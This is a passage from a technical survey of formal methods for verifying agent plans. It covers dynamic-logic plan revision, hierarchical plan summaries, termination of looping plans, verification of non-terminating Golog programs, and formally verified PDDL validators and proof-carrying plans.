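[c; π]ₙQ is equivalent to [c]₀[π]ₙQ and [π′]ₙ₋₁Q for every plan π′ that one revision can make from c; π.

The agent either carries out c now, with all n revisions still available, or revises the whole remaining plan and has one fewer. For "deliver; charge" with one revision allowed, the axiom gives three conditions:

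1. [deliver]₀[charge]₁(n = 0) is true for lack of any runs, because the robot cannot carry out an abstract step directly.
2. [carry; charge]₀(n = 0) is true, because the robot moves the only box and then charges.
3. [charge]₀(n = 0) is false, because one box is left.

The third condition exposes the run that the ordinary rule missed. Each use of the axiom shortens the plan or lowers the number of revisions, so the calculation always ends.

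Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that their axioms are sound and complete for a fixed n. A real agent has no limit on revisions, so proving [π]Q requires a proof of [π]ₙQ for every n. They suggest handling this infinite list of premises by induction on n.

Even simple cases take some work to prove. Suppose the only rule is that "charge" may become "charge; charge", and we want to prove that the battery is at 100 after any number of revisions. The paper's inductive proof for a rule of this form needs assumptions about "charge; charge", "charge; charge; charge" and so on. A shorter argument is that the robot can only charge one or more times, and the battery is at 100 after the last charge. But somebody has to notice this pattern, and there may not be one when a rule's left-hand side is a longer plan. The paper describes the infinite system as "more of theoretical than practical importance".

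*Reasoning about Plan Revision in Agent Programs* (Alechina, 2012) presented a later logic with stricter revision rules. Abstract steps expand like procedures, and the agent can revise any other plan only when it cannot carry out the next step. For example, a cleaning robot that can't move right in the normal way may replace that action with a slower, more reliable one. The logic also has an operator that means "the agent's current plan is π, for goal κ". This makes the plan part of the state, so revising it is an action that changes the state, like any other. This version covers agents that pursue one plan at a time.

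### A contract for an abstract step

Even if an agent never revises its plans, they may contain abstract steps such as "transmit the results", with several plans in the library for carrying out each step. In Rosenschein's approach, the designer wrote the contract for such a step first and then looked for a lower-level plan that satisfied it. Designers of agent libraries usually supply the lower-level plans but no contract for the step itself, so a program has to compute the contract.

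*Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans* (De Silva, Sardina and Padgham, 2016) gives an algorithm for summarising the preconditions and effects of hierarchical plans. It also suits hierarchical task network planners, which look for a workable way to break down a task before they act. The algorithm allows variables, so one summary can cover every location a robot might visit. Earlier methods by Bradley Clement and colleagues and by John Thangarajah and colleagues had no variables and needed a separate summary for each location.

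For each step, the algorithm computes a precondition and two lists of effects. An effect on the "must" list holds at the end of every successful run, and one on the "mentioned" list may hold. The algorithm works from the bottom of the hierarchy to the top:

1. For a basic action, the must list contains everything the action adds or deletes.
2. For a sequence, an effect of one step stays on the must list if no later step might undo it. If a later step might undo it, the effect moves to the mentioned list. If a later step is certain to undo it, the algorithm drops it.
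3. For an abstract step, the must list contains the effects that are on the must lists of all its plans. Every other effect on any of their lists goes on the mentioned list.
4. The precondition of an abstract step is that at least one of its plans is applicable.

The paper's example is a Mars rover that analyses soil and sends the results to its lander. The rover can transmit them by radio or drive to the lander and upload them.

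| Step | Must hold at the end | May hold at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Connect; send; disconnect | Results sent; no connection | – |
| Drive to the lander; upload | Results sent; at the lander; not at the soil site | Instruments calibrated |
| Transmit the results | Results sent | No connection; at the lander; not at the soil site; instruments calibrated |

A planner can therefore count on the results reaching the lander but not on the rover's position afterwards.

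Dropping an effect that is certain to be undone prevents an error higher in the plan hierarchy. Suppose a robot opens a door and then performs an abstract step with two possible plans. One plan shuts the door and reopens it, and the other leaves it alone, so the door ends up open either way. If the algorithm kept "door shut" as a possible effect of the first plan, it would wrongly list it as a possible final state.

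The precondition in step 4 assumes that every plan in the library can be completed in some way whenever its own condition holds, which the author has to ensure. Under that assumption, the computed precondition is exact. It holds precisely when at least one run of the step succeeds, written ⟨step⟩true in dynamic logic. The must list is a set of box formulas, because its effects hold after every successful run.

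The must list can be incomplete. In one example, an agent goes to work on a Friday, has drinks, and has plans for getting home by car, taxi or bus. Driving requires the agent to be sober, so only the taxi and the bus are possible, and either way the agent gets home without its car. The algorithm lists "no car" only as a possible effect, because it doesn't infer that the drinks rule out driving. To find every such case, it would have to decide whether one first-order formula implies another, which no algorithm can always do. De Silva and colleagues accept these omissions, and their algorithm runs in polynomial time. They also cite earlier work in which the planner UMCP searched considerably faster by using only lists of mentioned effects.

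With these summaries, an ordinary planner can treat each abstract step as a single STRIPS operator, but the convention that unlisted facts stay the same is unsafe. Suppose a door is open and "fetch the tool" has two plans, one of which shuts the door. The must list contains only "has the tool". If the next step requires both the tool and an open door, the planner will accept a sequence that fails when the robot chooses the plan that shuts the door.

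De Silva and colleagues therefore check each precondition against the mentioned effects of earlier steps. If they find a possible conflict that no step in between resolves, they search for a successful way to carry out the whole plan and discard the plan if there is none. Passing the check guarantees only that at least one successful way exists, so the agent still has to choose the right plan for each step.

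### Effects at the end and effects along the way

To obtain soil results, the rover picks up soil, measures its moisture and particle size, and drops it. In every run the rover has a soil sample at some point, but never at the end. Whether "has a soil sample" is a necessary effect of this plan depends on how "necessary effect" is defined.

Clement and colleagues include in a postcondition only effects that hold at the end of every execution, so the postcondition of this plan contains "has no soil sample". Thangarajah and colleagues also include effects that every execution brings about at some stage, so theirs contains "has a soil sample". Yao, de Silva and Logan point out this difference in *Reasoning about the Executability of Goal-Plan Trees* and use both notions.

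Clement's definition is the useful one when the rover finishes one plan before starting another. A planner that treated "has a soil sample" as a lasting result might send the rover to deliver soil it had already dropped. When plans overlap, intermediate effects also matter. Suppose another goal requires the rover's scoop to be empty. The scoop is empty by the end of the soil plan, so a postcondition that covers only the end can't reveal a conflict, but the two plans will clash if the rover starts on the other goal while measuring the soil. The algorithm of de Silva and colleagues drops "has a soil sample" from both lists, which is safe only because they assume plans run one after another.

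Yao and colleagues use contracts with a third part, the in-condition, which must hold throughout an action. While an action runs, the scheduler must not run another that would make the first one's in-condition false. For instance, the in-condition for measuring soil could be that the rover has a sample. Yao and colleagues also allow steps to run in parallel and actions to have uncertain outcomes. The necessary effects of an action with uncertain outcomes are those common to all its possible outcomes.

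### Programs whose steps are goals

A summary takes the plans as given and works out what they achieve. De Giacomo, Gerevini and colleagues (2015), in *Agent planning programs*, reverse this. Their programmer specifies what each step should achieve, and a computer finds the plans. An agent planning program is a network of decision points. Each transition between them has three formulas:

- a guard, which must hold before the agent may choose the transition;
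- a maintenance goal, which must hold while the plan is running, though it may become false in the final state;
- an achievement goal, which must hold at the end.

In their example, a researcher moves between home, work and the pub. From work she can go home or to the pub, and from the pub she can only go home, where the routine starts again. She decides where to go at run time, so a computer has to prepare plans for every choice she might make.

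A plan that satisfies its three formulas may still be unacceptable. Suppose the researcher drives to work and uses the last of her fuel. She has achieved her goal, but if she needs the car to get to the pub and can't refuel, the program will fail as soon as she chooses to go there. The plan for getting to work must therefore end in a state from which every permitted next transition has a suitable plan, and those plans must meet the same requirement.

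One plan per transition may not be enough, because the researcher might arrive at work with a full tank one day and a nearly empty one the next, and need different plans for the trip to the pub. De Giacomo and colleagues define a solution using pairs of a decision point and a state of the world. A set of such pairs is safe if, for every pair in it and every transition whose guard holds there, some plan achieves that transition's goals and always ends in a pair in the set. If the starting pair belongs to a safe set, the agent can continue forever, even though the program contains loops.

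De Giacomo and colleagues compute such a solution by treating the problem as a game in which one player requests transitions and the other must answer with plans. This method finds a solution whenever one exists, but it can take exponential time, and they prove that no method avoids this in the worst case. Even 20 yes-or-no facts and three decision points produce more than three million pairs of state and decision point to consider.

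De Giacomo and colleagues also developed a method for worlds in which every action has a single outcome. It calls an ordinary planner repeatedly, and when a plan leads to a state from which a later request is impossible, it goes back and tries another. It also adapts earlier plans, which saves time in loops. In experiments on standard planning problems, the method did well where it seldom had to backtrack, as in worlds without dead ends, and slowed as backtracking increased. In these tests they set every guard to true, so the planner had to prepare for all the transitions at each decision point.

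## When the plan may never finish

Each plan inside an agent planning program has to end before the agent can make its next choice. Like a triple, a box formula is true of any plan that has no terminating run, so it can't guarantee that a plan ends. "Charge; go back to the start" has no terminating run, and neither does "carry; carry" if the robot starts with b = 15, so even [plan]false is true of both. Claßen and Lakemeyer (2008) note in *A Logic for Non-Terminating Golog Programs* that any formula is "vacuously true" after a program that never terminates.

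The strict rule for carry rejects the plan that gets stuck but accepts the one that charges forever. To rule out endless plans as well, we need to prove that the plan terminates.

### A variant for plan B

Plan B repeats "if b is below 20, charge; then carry" while n is above 0. Dijkstra's conditions Hₖ already showed that it ends. A variant gives the same result more directly, with n as the quantity that falls:

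1. Each pass ends. It contains no inner loop, and the strict rule showed that the robot can always execute carry when it gets there.
2. Each pass lowers n. If n = k at the start of the pass, charging leaves it at k and carry reduces it to k − 1.
3. The fall can't continue forever, because n is a whole number and the loop goes on only while n is above 0.

Plan B therefore ends after exactly as many passes as there are boxes. Step 2 depends on the frame condition of charge. If its contract did not mention n, we could not rule out that charging puts boxes back on the pile. Step 3 depends on n being a whole number, because a quantity that halves with each pass keeps falling but never reaches 0. The battery level would not work as a variant, because charging raises it.

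### A robot that drops boxes

Suppose the robot sometimes drops the box it is carrying and has to start again. A failed attempt uses 10 units of charge and leaves n unchanged, so carry now links the state (b, n) to both (b − 10, n − 1) and (b − 10, n). For any n ≥ 0, both of these formulas are still true:

- [B](n = 0), because the loop still ends only when no boxes are left.
- ⟨B⟩(n = 0), because every attempt might succeed.

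But if there is at least one box, plan B also has an endless run, in which every attempt fails and the robot recharges whenever its battery is low. The two formulas together therefore don't imply total correctness. The termination proof fails at step 2, since a pass may leave n unchanged.

Now suppose a failed attempt can also break the robot's gripper, and no attempt succeeds after that. If the gripper is intact at the start, both formulas are still true, although one bad attempt is enough to leave the robot trying forever. A longer formula separates the two robots:

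[((n > 0)?; A)∗]⟨B⟩(n = 0)

It means that after any number of passes, plan B can still finish with every box moved. This holds for the robot whose only fault is dropping boxes, but not for the one whose gripper can break.

How much the endless run matters depends on its probability. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The probability of k failures in a row is 0.2ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows, so the endless run has probability zero. A box takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, and three boxes take 3.75.

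This conclusion depends on the attempts being independent as well as on the figure of 0.8. Suppose instead that the robot never drops a box it can lift, but one box in five is too heavy for it. The first attempt at a box still succeeds with probability 0.8, but trying again doesn't help. The probability that it can lift all three boxes is 0.8³ = 0.512, so plan B runs forever almost half the time. If the state records only b and n, both robots have the same contract for carry, "n falls by 1 or stays the same", so we can't distinguish them with any proof from that contract.

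### Strong and strong cyclic plans

Planning researchers usually make a weaker assumption, called fairness, which involves no probabilities. Belle's *Analyzing Generalized Planning Under Nondeterminism* describes it as the assumption that if the robot performs an action infinitely often, each of the action's possible outcomes also occurs infinitely often. If the robot kept trying forever in a fair run, it would succeed infinitely often. That is impossible with a finite pile, so every fair run of plan B ends. Fairness does not limit the number of attempts, however, and the assumption is false for the robot with the heavy box.

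Alessandro Cimatti and colleagues gave the standard definitions in 2003, for worlds with finitely many states. A plan is a weak solution if at least one run from each starting state ends at the goal. It is a strong solution if no run can cycle and every run ends at the goal. A strong cyclic solution may contain cycles, but it must be able to end from every state it can reach, and it may end only at the goal. Under fairness, every run of a strong cyclic solution reaches the goal.

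If the carry action is reliable, plan B is a strong solution. If the robot can drop boxes, plan B is only strong cyclic, because a robot that starts at b = 90 can fail nine times, recharge once and be back at b = 90 with the pile unchanged. If the gripper can break, plan B is only a weak solution. Belle describes strong cyclic planning as the usual aim when outcomes are uncertain but the agent can observe them, because it lets the agent retry until it succeeds.

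### Policies in dynamic logic

Bolander, Engesser and colleagues (2019), in *The Dynamic Logic of Policies and Contingent Planning*, looked for a dynamic logic operator that expresses strong solutions. In their example, a traveller wants to get from home to work. A friend gives her a lift and, depending on the traffic, drops her at the train station or a bus station. She can get to work by cab from either place, by tram from the train station, or by bus from the bus station. No tram runs from the bus station, and the bus from the train station goes somewhere else.

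In the plan "ride; tram", the ride may end at the train station or the bus station. From the train station, the tram takes her to work, so ⟨ride; tram⟩work is true. From the bus station, the plan has no terminating run, so every run that terminates ends at work and [ride; tram]work is also true. Both formulas are true even though the plan may leave her stranded at the bus station.

Bolander and colleagues add a third operator, written ([π])Q and read as "π is strong for Q". It has four axioms:

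- For a basic action a, ([a])Q is equivalent to ⟨a⟩true and [a]Q. The agent can perform a, and Q holds after every outcome.
- ([α; β])Q is equivalent to ([α])([β])Q.
- ([P?])Q is equivalent to "P and Q".
- ([α ∪ β])Q means that at least one of ([α])true and ([β])true holds, and that each option for which it holds also guarantees Q.

For "ride; tram", the second axiom requires ([tram])work at both stations. This is false at the bus station, where she can't take a tram, so the operator rejects the plan. It accepts "ride; (tram ∪ cab)", because only the cab is possible at the bus station and either choice gets her to work from the train station. The choice "tram ∪ bus" fails at the train station, because she could take the bus and end up in the wrong place.

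The new operator depends on more than a program's start and end states. "Ride" and "(ride; at the bus station?) ∪ (ride; not at the bus station?)" relate the same start and end states, so the box and diamond give the same results for both. But in the second program the traveller must choose a branch before she knows where her friend will drop her, and either branch may fail at its test, so only the first program is strong for "true".

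A policy is a table that lists which actions the agent may take in each state and where it may stop. Bolander and colleagues give procedures for turning a program into a policy and a policy into a program. They prove that ([π])Q is true exactly when the policy made from π is a strong solution for the goal Q. They also prove that a planning problem has a strong solution exactly when some program without iteration is strong for its goal. The axioms reduce every formula with the new operator to one in ordinary dynamic logic, which existing solvers can check. They assume that different outcomes of an action always differ in some basic fact, because otherwise no test in the program could distinguish them.

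These results don't cover loops, so they don't cover retrying until an action succeeds. A program without loops contains a fixed number of attempts, and a robot that drops boxes could fail at all of them, so no such program is strong for "the box has moved".

### Five criteria for plans with loops

Belle starts from a definition of correctness by Hector Levesque, one of Golog's designers. Under it, a plan is correct if, from every starting state the agent considers possible, it leads to a final state in which the goal holds. This is adequate if every action has a single outcome, because the plan then has only one run from each state. If outcomes vary, a plan meets the definition even if only one run from each state reaches the goal. Belle therefore splits correctness into five criteria. The table shows how they apply to plan B when it starts with at least one box.

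| Criterion | Reliable carry | Robot may drop boxes | Gripper may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONE: some run ends at the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PC: every run that ends does so at the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TER: every unfinished run can still be completed | Yes | Yes | No |
| BND: some number limits the length of every run | Yes | No | No |
| ACYC: no run visits a state twice | Yes | No | No |

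A plan is a weak solution if it satisfies ONE, a strong cyclic solution if it satisfies PC and TER, and a strong solution if it satisfies PC and ACYC. When every action has a single outcome, ONE is equivalent to PC and TER together, and TER implies BND. With uncertain outcomes, neither result holds, as the table shows. BND always implies TER, because Belle assumes that plans never get stuck at an action they can't execute.

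ACYC implies BND only if there are finitely many states. If we add a counter of attempts to the state of the robot that drops boxes, no state can occur twice, but the robot can still keep trying forever. For worlds with infinitely many states, Belle therefore prefers the combination of PC and BND. No plan for this robot can satisfy both, since every attempt may fail.

The robot could give up after ten attempts. This plan satisfies BND but not PC, because boxes may be left over. With three boxes and attempts that succeed independently with probability 0.8, some are left over in only about one in 13,000 runs. The owner may prefer this plan to a robot that never gives up, but has to weaken the postcondition to "n = 0 or the robot has made ten attempts".

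Belle also states that TER is equivalent to termination with probability 1 when each action's outcomes are discrete rather than continuous. This is correct for finitely many states but not in general. Suppose the gripper wears out, so that the first attempt at a box succeeds with probability 1/4, the next with probability 1/9, then 1/16 and so on. Every attempt might succeed, so TER holds. But the probability that they all fail is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × ..., which equals 1/2.

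With continuous outcomes, a plan can also violate TER even though it finishes with probability 1. In Belle's example, an agent chooses which tree to fell by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. Every number gives a wooden tree except exactly 0, which gives a steel tree that the agent will chop at forever. The chance of drawing exactly 0 is zero, but the endless run is still one of the plan's possible runs.

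Belle constructs nine examples to show that some problems rule out the stronger guarantees. They combine three levels of termination (bounded, with probability 1, or with a lower probability) with three levels of success at the goal. In one, the agent flips a coin and can then fell a small tree if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the agent's only action is to flip again, and the coin will land heads every time. No plan for this problem is certain to finish at the goal, or even does so with probability 1. The agent could stop after heads, but it would not have felled the tree. Belle compares this to a robot on Mars that may fall into a ditch and never get out. If the only route passes the ditch, the robot's owners can at best estimate the probability of success.

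### One plan for any number of objects

A generalized plan solves a whole class of problems, such as unstacking towers of any height. *A new representation and associated algorithms for generalized planning* (Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein, 2010) describes a system that builds such plans from examples. The system takes a plan that works for one problem, say a tower of a few blocks, and applies it to an abstract state that groups all objects with the same properties. If an abstract state comes up twice, the steps between the two occurrences may form a loop. The system must then check whether the loop ends and what state it leads to.

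It does this by counting the objects of each kind. Each action in the loop must change each count by a fixed amount, and whether the plan stays in the loop must depend on comparing a count with a constant. The count after k passes is then the starting count plus k times the change per pass. Because the counts change by the same amount every time, a comparison that holds in both the first and the last pass also holds in every pass between them, so we only need to check those two.

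In one example, each pass of the loop moves one object away from a location, and the plan exits during the pass that begins with one object left. If the location starts with r objects, where r is greater than 1, the loop completes r − 1 passes. With ten objects, the plan completes nine passes and exits during the tenth.

The same arithmetic works for the plan "while n is above 0, carry" with a reliable carry action. Each pass lowers n by 1 and b by 10. The loop ends after n passes, and the last pass begins with b − 10 × (n − 1) units of charge. This must be at least 10, so the precondition is b ≥ 10 × n. The calculation gives us this condition, which we had to think of ourselves when we proved the plan with an invariant.

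The method handles only simple loops, without inner loops or branches that rejoin. It cannot handle Plan B, because the robot may or may not charge before it carries.

Sieve, a test that Srivastava and others introduced in 2011, can handle such branches. It applies to plans whose description records only whether each action raises or lowers a quantity, and whether the quantity is zero. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) describes the procedure, which treats the plan as a graph with actions as its arrows:

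1. Find a part of the graph in which every point can be reached from every other.
2. Look for a quantity that some action in this part lowers and no action in it raises.
3. Delete the arrows in this part that lower the quantity. No run can follow them forever, because the quantity would run out.
4. Repeat until no cycles are left or there is nothing more to delete.

If no cycles are left, the plan terminates. In plan B, carry lowers n and nothing raises it, so the procedure deletes carry. Only charge remains, and it doesn't form a cycle by itself, so plan B passes. If the robot may drop boxes, the arrow for a failed attempt stays in the graph because it lowers only b, which charge raises again. The cycle therefore remains, and the plan fails the test.

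*Hierarchical Decomposition and Analysis for Generalized Planning* (2022) explains that Sieve accepts exactly the plans that terminate when the amounts of the changes are unknown. When the amounts are fixed, every plan Sieve accepts terminates, but it may also reject some plans that terminate. For example, suppose a robot repeatedly adds one box to a pile and then removes two, until the pile is empty. The pile shrinks by one box per pass, but Sieve rejects the plan because the loop both raises and lowers the number of boxes. A later version, Progress-Sieve, also covers quantities with an upper limit, such as the charge in a battery.

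### What makes termination decidable

Srivastava and colleagues point out that plans with loops and branches come close to the power of ordinary programs, so in general no algorithm can decide whether they terminate. The reason is the halting problem, which also rules out a complete proof system for triples. We can still prove that a particular plan ends, as we did for plan B.

An algorithm can decide whether a plan finishes if we restrict the world, the plan or the description of the actions. If the number of states is finite, it's enough to check whether a state repeats. For example, if the robot has at most five boxes to move and carry is reliable, there are only 505 states in which a pass of plan B can begin. If the plan began a 506th pass, it would have started two passes in the same state, and would repeat the same steps forever. SOTERIA restricts the plan by not allowing cycles.

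Srivastava and colleagues also restrict the plan, by allowing only loops of a simple form. They report that actions in the class of worlds they consider, which includes the blocks world and delivery problems, can express any computation. The simple loops still let them calculate when their plans work. Sieve can decide exactly whether a plan terminates under a description of the actions that leaves out the amounts, because this omission makes the question easier. It also makes some plans that do terminate look as if they might not.

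### Plans that are meant to run forever

Some robot programs are not supposed to finish. Claßen and Lakemeyer consider an office robot that repeatedly takes a coffee request from a queue, then fetches and delivers the coffee, or waits if the queue is empty. A postcondition is the wrong specification for this program, since there is no final state in which to evaluate it. Their logic, ESG, therefore has a second kind of box, which covers both finite and infinite runs. The formula after this box can use the operators "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". With these we can write "whenever somebody requests coffee, the robot will eventually select that request" and "it is possible that the robot never selects a request".

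Both are true of the coffee robot. The second describes a run in which nobody wants coffee. The first holds because the queue has a fixed length. Requests can arrive between any two of the robot's actions, but once the queue is full, no more can arrive until the robot selects one. If the queue had no limit, new requests could keep arriving without the robot ever getting a turn, and the owner would have to assume fairness here too.

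Claßen and Lakemeyer also give an algorithm for checking such properties. It turns the program into a graph, which for the coffee robot has three points: choosing what to do, having selected a request, and holding the coffee. To check whether the robot might never select a request, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Label every point with the condition "the last action did not select a request".
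2. Strengthen each label by requiring that some possible next action leads to a point whose own label will then hold. Regression turns this into a condition on the present state.
3. Repeat step 2 until the labels stop changing.

For a queue with room for two requests, the labels stop changing after five rounds. The label at the starting point is then "the last action did not select a request, and the queue is empty", which is true when the robot starts. Even if infinitely many people could order coffee, the labels only need to distinguish an empty queue, a queue with one request and a full queue.

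The algorithm covers only some of the formulas that the logic can express. For example, it does not cover the guarantee that the robot will eventually select every request. The check itself may also never finish, because the labels can keep changing forever and no algorithm can always decide whether two first-order labels are equivalent.

Claßen, Liebenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Decidable Verification of Non-Terminating Golog Programs*, found three restrictions that together guarantee an answer:

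- Formulas use at most two variables, so that a computer can always compare two labels.
- The effects of actions have a limited form. One permitted form is that an effect may not depend on facts that change. "Dropping a fragile object breaks it" is allowed if fragility is permanent, but "painting works only if there is paint left" is not.
- The program may choose an object only from a fixed, finite list.

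With effects of that form, regressing a condition through the same action again adds nothing new. The program contains finitely many actions, so only finitely many labels can arise and the algorithm must stop. Claßen and colleagues also report that dropping any of the three restrictions makes the problem undecidable again. In their example, a robot repeatedly goes to a room, loads the dirty dishes it finds there and takes them to the kitchen. As written, its program may choose any room and any dish, so the designer would have to list them all by name for the guarantee to apply.

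## Plans that carry a machine-checked proof, 2004 to 2021

A classical planner's output is much simpler than a Golog program. It is a finite list of actions for one fully described starting state, with no loops, so termination is not a concern. The plan can still fail if an action's precondition is false when the robot reaches that action, or if the goal is false at the end. A plan validator checks for both faults by replaying the plan, computing each state in turn from the action descriptions.

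Planners usually read these descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. A domain file specifies each action's precondition and effects, as in STRIPS, and a problem file specifies the starting state and the goal. Any fact not listed in the starting state counts as false.

### Replaying a plan

Suppose blocks a and b are on a table, both are clear, and the robot's hand is empty. The goal is to have a on b, and the plan is "pick up a; put a on b". A validator replays it as follows:

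1. Picking up a requires an empty hand, and a must be clear and on the table. All three facts are in the state. The validator deletes "the hand is empty" and "a is on the table" and adds "the robot holds a".
2. Putting a on b requires that the robot holds a, that b is clear and that a and b are different blocks. This is also true. The validator deletes "the robot holds a" and "b is clear" and adds "a is on b" and "the hand is empty".
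3. The goal is in the final state, so the plan is valid.

Because every fact in the starting state is known, the validator never has to fork, call a solver or find an invariant. It looks up a few facts for each action, so the work grows with the length of the plan, not the number of possible states. The verdict covers only this starting state, so if b had another block on it, the validator would have to replay the plan again.

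In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe the validator they first built for the third International Planning Competition, whose entrants produced more than 5,000 plans. A validator needs an agreed definition of a valid plan. In *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, Howey and Long (2003) credit the competition's version of PDDL with providing one. VAL also handles actions that change a quantity continuously over time, such as charging a battery at a given rate.

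### A validator with a correctness proof

A validator is a program, so it may contain errors. VAL is written in C++ with many optimisations, which make it hard to see whether the code follows the definition of a valid plan. Patrik Haslum wrote another validator, INVAL, to follow the definition more closely, but it is much slower. Abdulaziz and Lammich avoided this trade-off in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (2018) by separating the definition from the program. They worked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

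They first defined a valid plan in ordinary mathematical terms, such as sets, without considering speed. The definition takes about 50 lines, compared with 163 for the corresponding code in INVAL and 224 in VAL. They then wrote a fast checking program and proved that, for every problem and every plan, it accepts the plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. Isabelle generated the executable code from this program.

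The comparison with the older tools turned up several errors:

- VAL could confuse two different facts. If the objects were called OA, OB, O and AOB, it treated "P holds of OA and OB" as the same fact as "P holds of O and AOB". Abdulaziz and Lammich used this to construct an incorrect plan that VAL accepted.
- VAL sometimes rejected a valid plan that contained an action without a precondition.
- VAL crashed on 111 of the competition problems they tried.
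- INVAL ran forever on domains whose types were defined in a circle, if its type checker was on.

Only the crashes had shown up on the competition problems, so years of use on those problems might not have revealed the other errors.

The proof did not make the validator much slower. In the "visitall" domain, where all three tools accepted the same number of plans, the verified validator's slowest check took about two and a half times as long as VAL's. INVAL's slowest check took 39 times as long as the verified validator's.

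The proof doesn't cover the code that reads the PDDL files and displays the result. It also can't show that the definition matches what planning researchers mean by a valid plan. Abdulaziz and Lammich therefore proved some theorems about the definition, for example that a well-typed plan never leads to a state with undeclared facts. Abdulaziz and Koller's 2022 paper, *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, presented a verified validator for plans whose actions take time.

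### Actions as triples

Abdulaziz and Lammich proved a checker correct once and could then use it on any plan. In *Proof-Carrying Plans* (2020), Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick instead produced a separate proof for each plan. The name refers to proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a proof its recipient can check.

In their logic, a precondition or postcondition is a list of facts, each marked true or false. No fact may appear twice, which rules out contradictions. Facts that are not on the list may be either true or false, so one list can describe many states. The domain file supplies a triple for each action, and five rules combine these triples:

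- **ApplyAction** takes an action's triple from the domain and replaces its variables with particular objects. It also checks conditions such as "x and y are different".
- **Composition** joins two plans if the facts after the first include all the facts required before the second.
- **Frame** adds the same fact to the precondition and the postcondition of an action, provided that the fact appears in neither.
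- **Weakening** adds facts to a precondition.
- **Shrink** removes facts from a postcondition.

The last two together have the same effect as Hoare's rule of consequence. The frame rule takes its name and inspiration from separation logic, a logic for programs that change data in memory, where it lets a proof about one part of memory ignore the rest. Hill and colleagues point out that separation logic was itself inspired by the frame problem in artificial intelligence, so the idea was returning to planning.

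The paper's main example is the plan "pick up a; put a on b". The table shows what each action's triple contains and what the frame rule has to add.

| | Pick up a | Put a on b |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Hand empty; a on table; a clear | Holding a; b clear |
| After | Hand not empty; a not on table; holding a; a clear | Not holding a; b not clear; a on b; hand empty |
| Added by the frame rule | b on table; b clear | a not on table; b on table; a clear |

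The proof then has four steps:

1. ApplyAction gives the triple for picking up a. The frame rule adds the two facts about b, because this triple doesn't mention b.
2. ApplyAction gives the triple for putting a on b, after checking that they are different blocks. The frame rule adds three more facts.
3. Composition compares the facts after the first action with those before the second. Everything the second action needs is there. "The hand is not empty" is left over, and composition drops it.
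4. Shrink removes everything from the final list except "a is on b" and "b is on the table".

The result is a triple for the whole plan. Its precondition is that both blocks are clear and on the table and the hand is empty. The same proof applies wherever a third block c is, as long as these facts hold. If the precondition leaves ten other facts open, one proof covers all 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of them.

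This wider result requires little extra work because the actions are simple. Each precondition is a list of single facts, and each action has the same effects wherever it can run, so the proof only has to track which facts are known. Rosenschein's light switch would not fit this description, because its effect depends on whether the light is already on. Tests, arithmetic and loops raise the difficulties described in earlier sections.

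### Why the frame rule stops at single actions

In separation logic the frame rule applies to whole programs, but Hill and colleagues restrict it to single actions and show why with an example. The first action starts with `a` clear, and it makes `a` not clear and `b` clear. The second makes `a` clear again. Composition may drop "`b` is clear", because the second action doesn't need it. This leaves a correct triple for the two-step plan, in which `a` is clear before and after.

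This triple no longer mentions b. If the frame rule applied to it, we could add "b is not clear" to both sides and conclude that b is still not clear at the end, although the first action cleared it. A single action's triple, however, lists everything the action changes, so a fact missing from it must be unchanged.

A PDDL action's effects list only the facts it changes. The effects of lifting x off another block, for example, omit "x is clear", because x stays clear. If the translation copied only the effects into the postcondition, this fact would be lost. The frame rule could not restore it, because that rule carries over only facts outside the precondition. The tool therefore also copies every unchanged fact from the precondition to the postcondition.

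The ban on contradictory lists exposed an ambiguity in how planners treat PDDL. Driving a car from the museum to the museum both deletes and adds the fact "the car is at the museum". Hill and colleagues report that planners disagree about whether the car is there afterwards, because the result depends on which change comes first. Hill and colleagues' logic rejects the action. Abdulaziz and Lammich's definition deletes facts before adding any, so the car is still at the museum. Either choice removes the ambiguity, but a plan that one tool accepts may fail in the other.

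### The soundness proof and the handler

Hill and colleagues connect these proofs to the plan's execution with an action handler, a function that takes an action and a state and returns the next state. A handler is well formed if, whenever an action's precondition holds, the new state satisfies the action's postcondition and preserves every other known fact. By the soundness theorem, if the rules prove {P} plan {Q} and the handler is well formed, then running the plan from any state that satisfies P ends in a state that satisfies Q.

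The proof is by induction on how the triple was derived, with one case for each rule. The composition case is easy. The first plan ends in a state that meets the second plan's precondition, so the second plan ends in a state that satisfies Q. The theorem does not cover a robot that drops blocks, because the robot's handler is not well formed.

Hill and colleagues carried out the whole proof in Agda, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. In Agda, a logical claim is a type, and a proof of it is a program of that type. A proved plan therefore becomes a function from states that satisfy P to states that satisfy Q, and Agda checks the proof when it checks the function's type. Agda can also compile the plan and its handler into an executable program. Hill and colleagues suggest loading such programs onto robots, but they tested the compiled examples only on a computer.

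A script translates the PDDL files into Agda and writes the proof for a given plan, so users don't have to prove anything by hand. For four benchmark plans of 9 to 24 actions, it wrote each proof in less than 0.1 seconds, and Agda took between 10 and 42 seconds to check it. Nobody has verified the script. Agda will reject a faulty proof, but if the script mistranslates the domain, Agda may accept a correct proof about the wrong actions.

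Most of the checking time went to facts that did not change. The proof for the 24-action plan applied rules 887 times, and 838 of those applications were of the frame rule, because the script carries every known fact through every action. Raphael had objected to the same kind of work in Green's planner fifty years earlier. Hill and colleagues regarded many of the frame-rule steps as redundant and planned to remove them.

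### Requirements the planner does not know about

*Actions You Can Handle* (Hill, Daggitt and colleagues, 2021) calls a property intrinsic if the planner respects it because it is part of an action's precondition. Other properties the user wants are extrinsic. A property may be left out of the domain because the planner's language cannot express it, because it depends on information available only during the run, or because most plans satisfy it anyway and adding it would slow down every search.

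In the paper's example, three taxis carry passengers between three locations. The plan has three steps:

1. Taxi 3 takes person 3 from location 3 to location 1.
2. Taxi 1 drives empty from location 1 to location 2.
3. Taxi 3 takes person 1 from location 1 to location 3.

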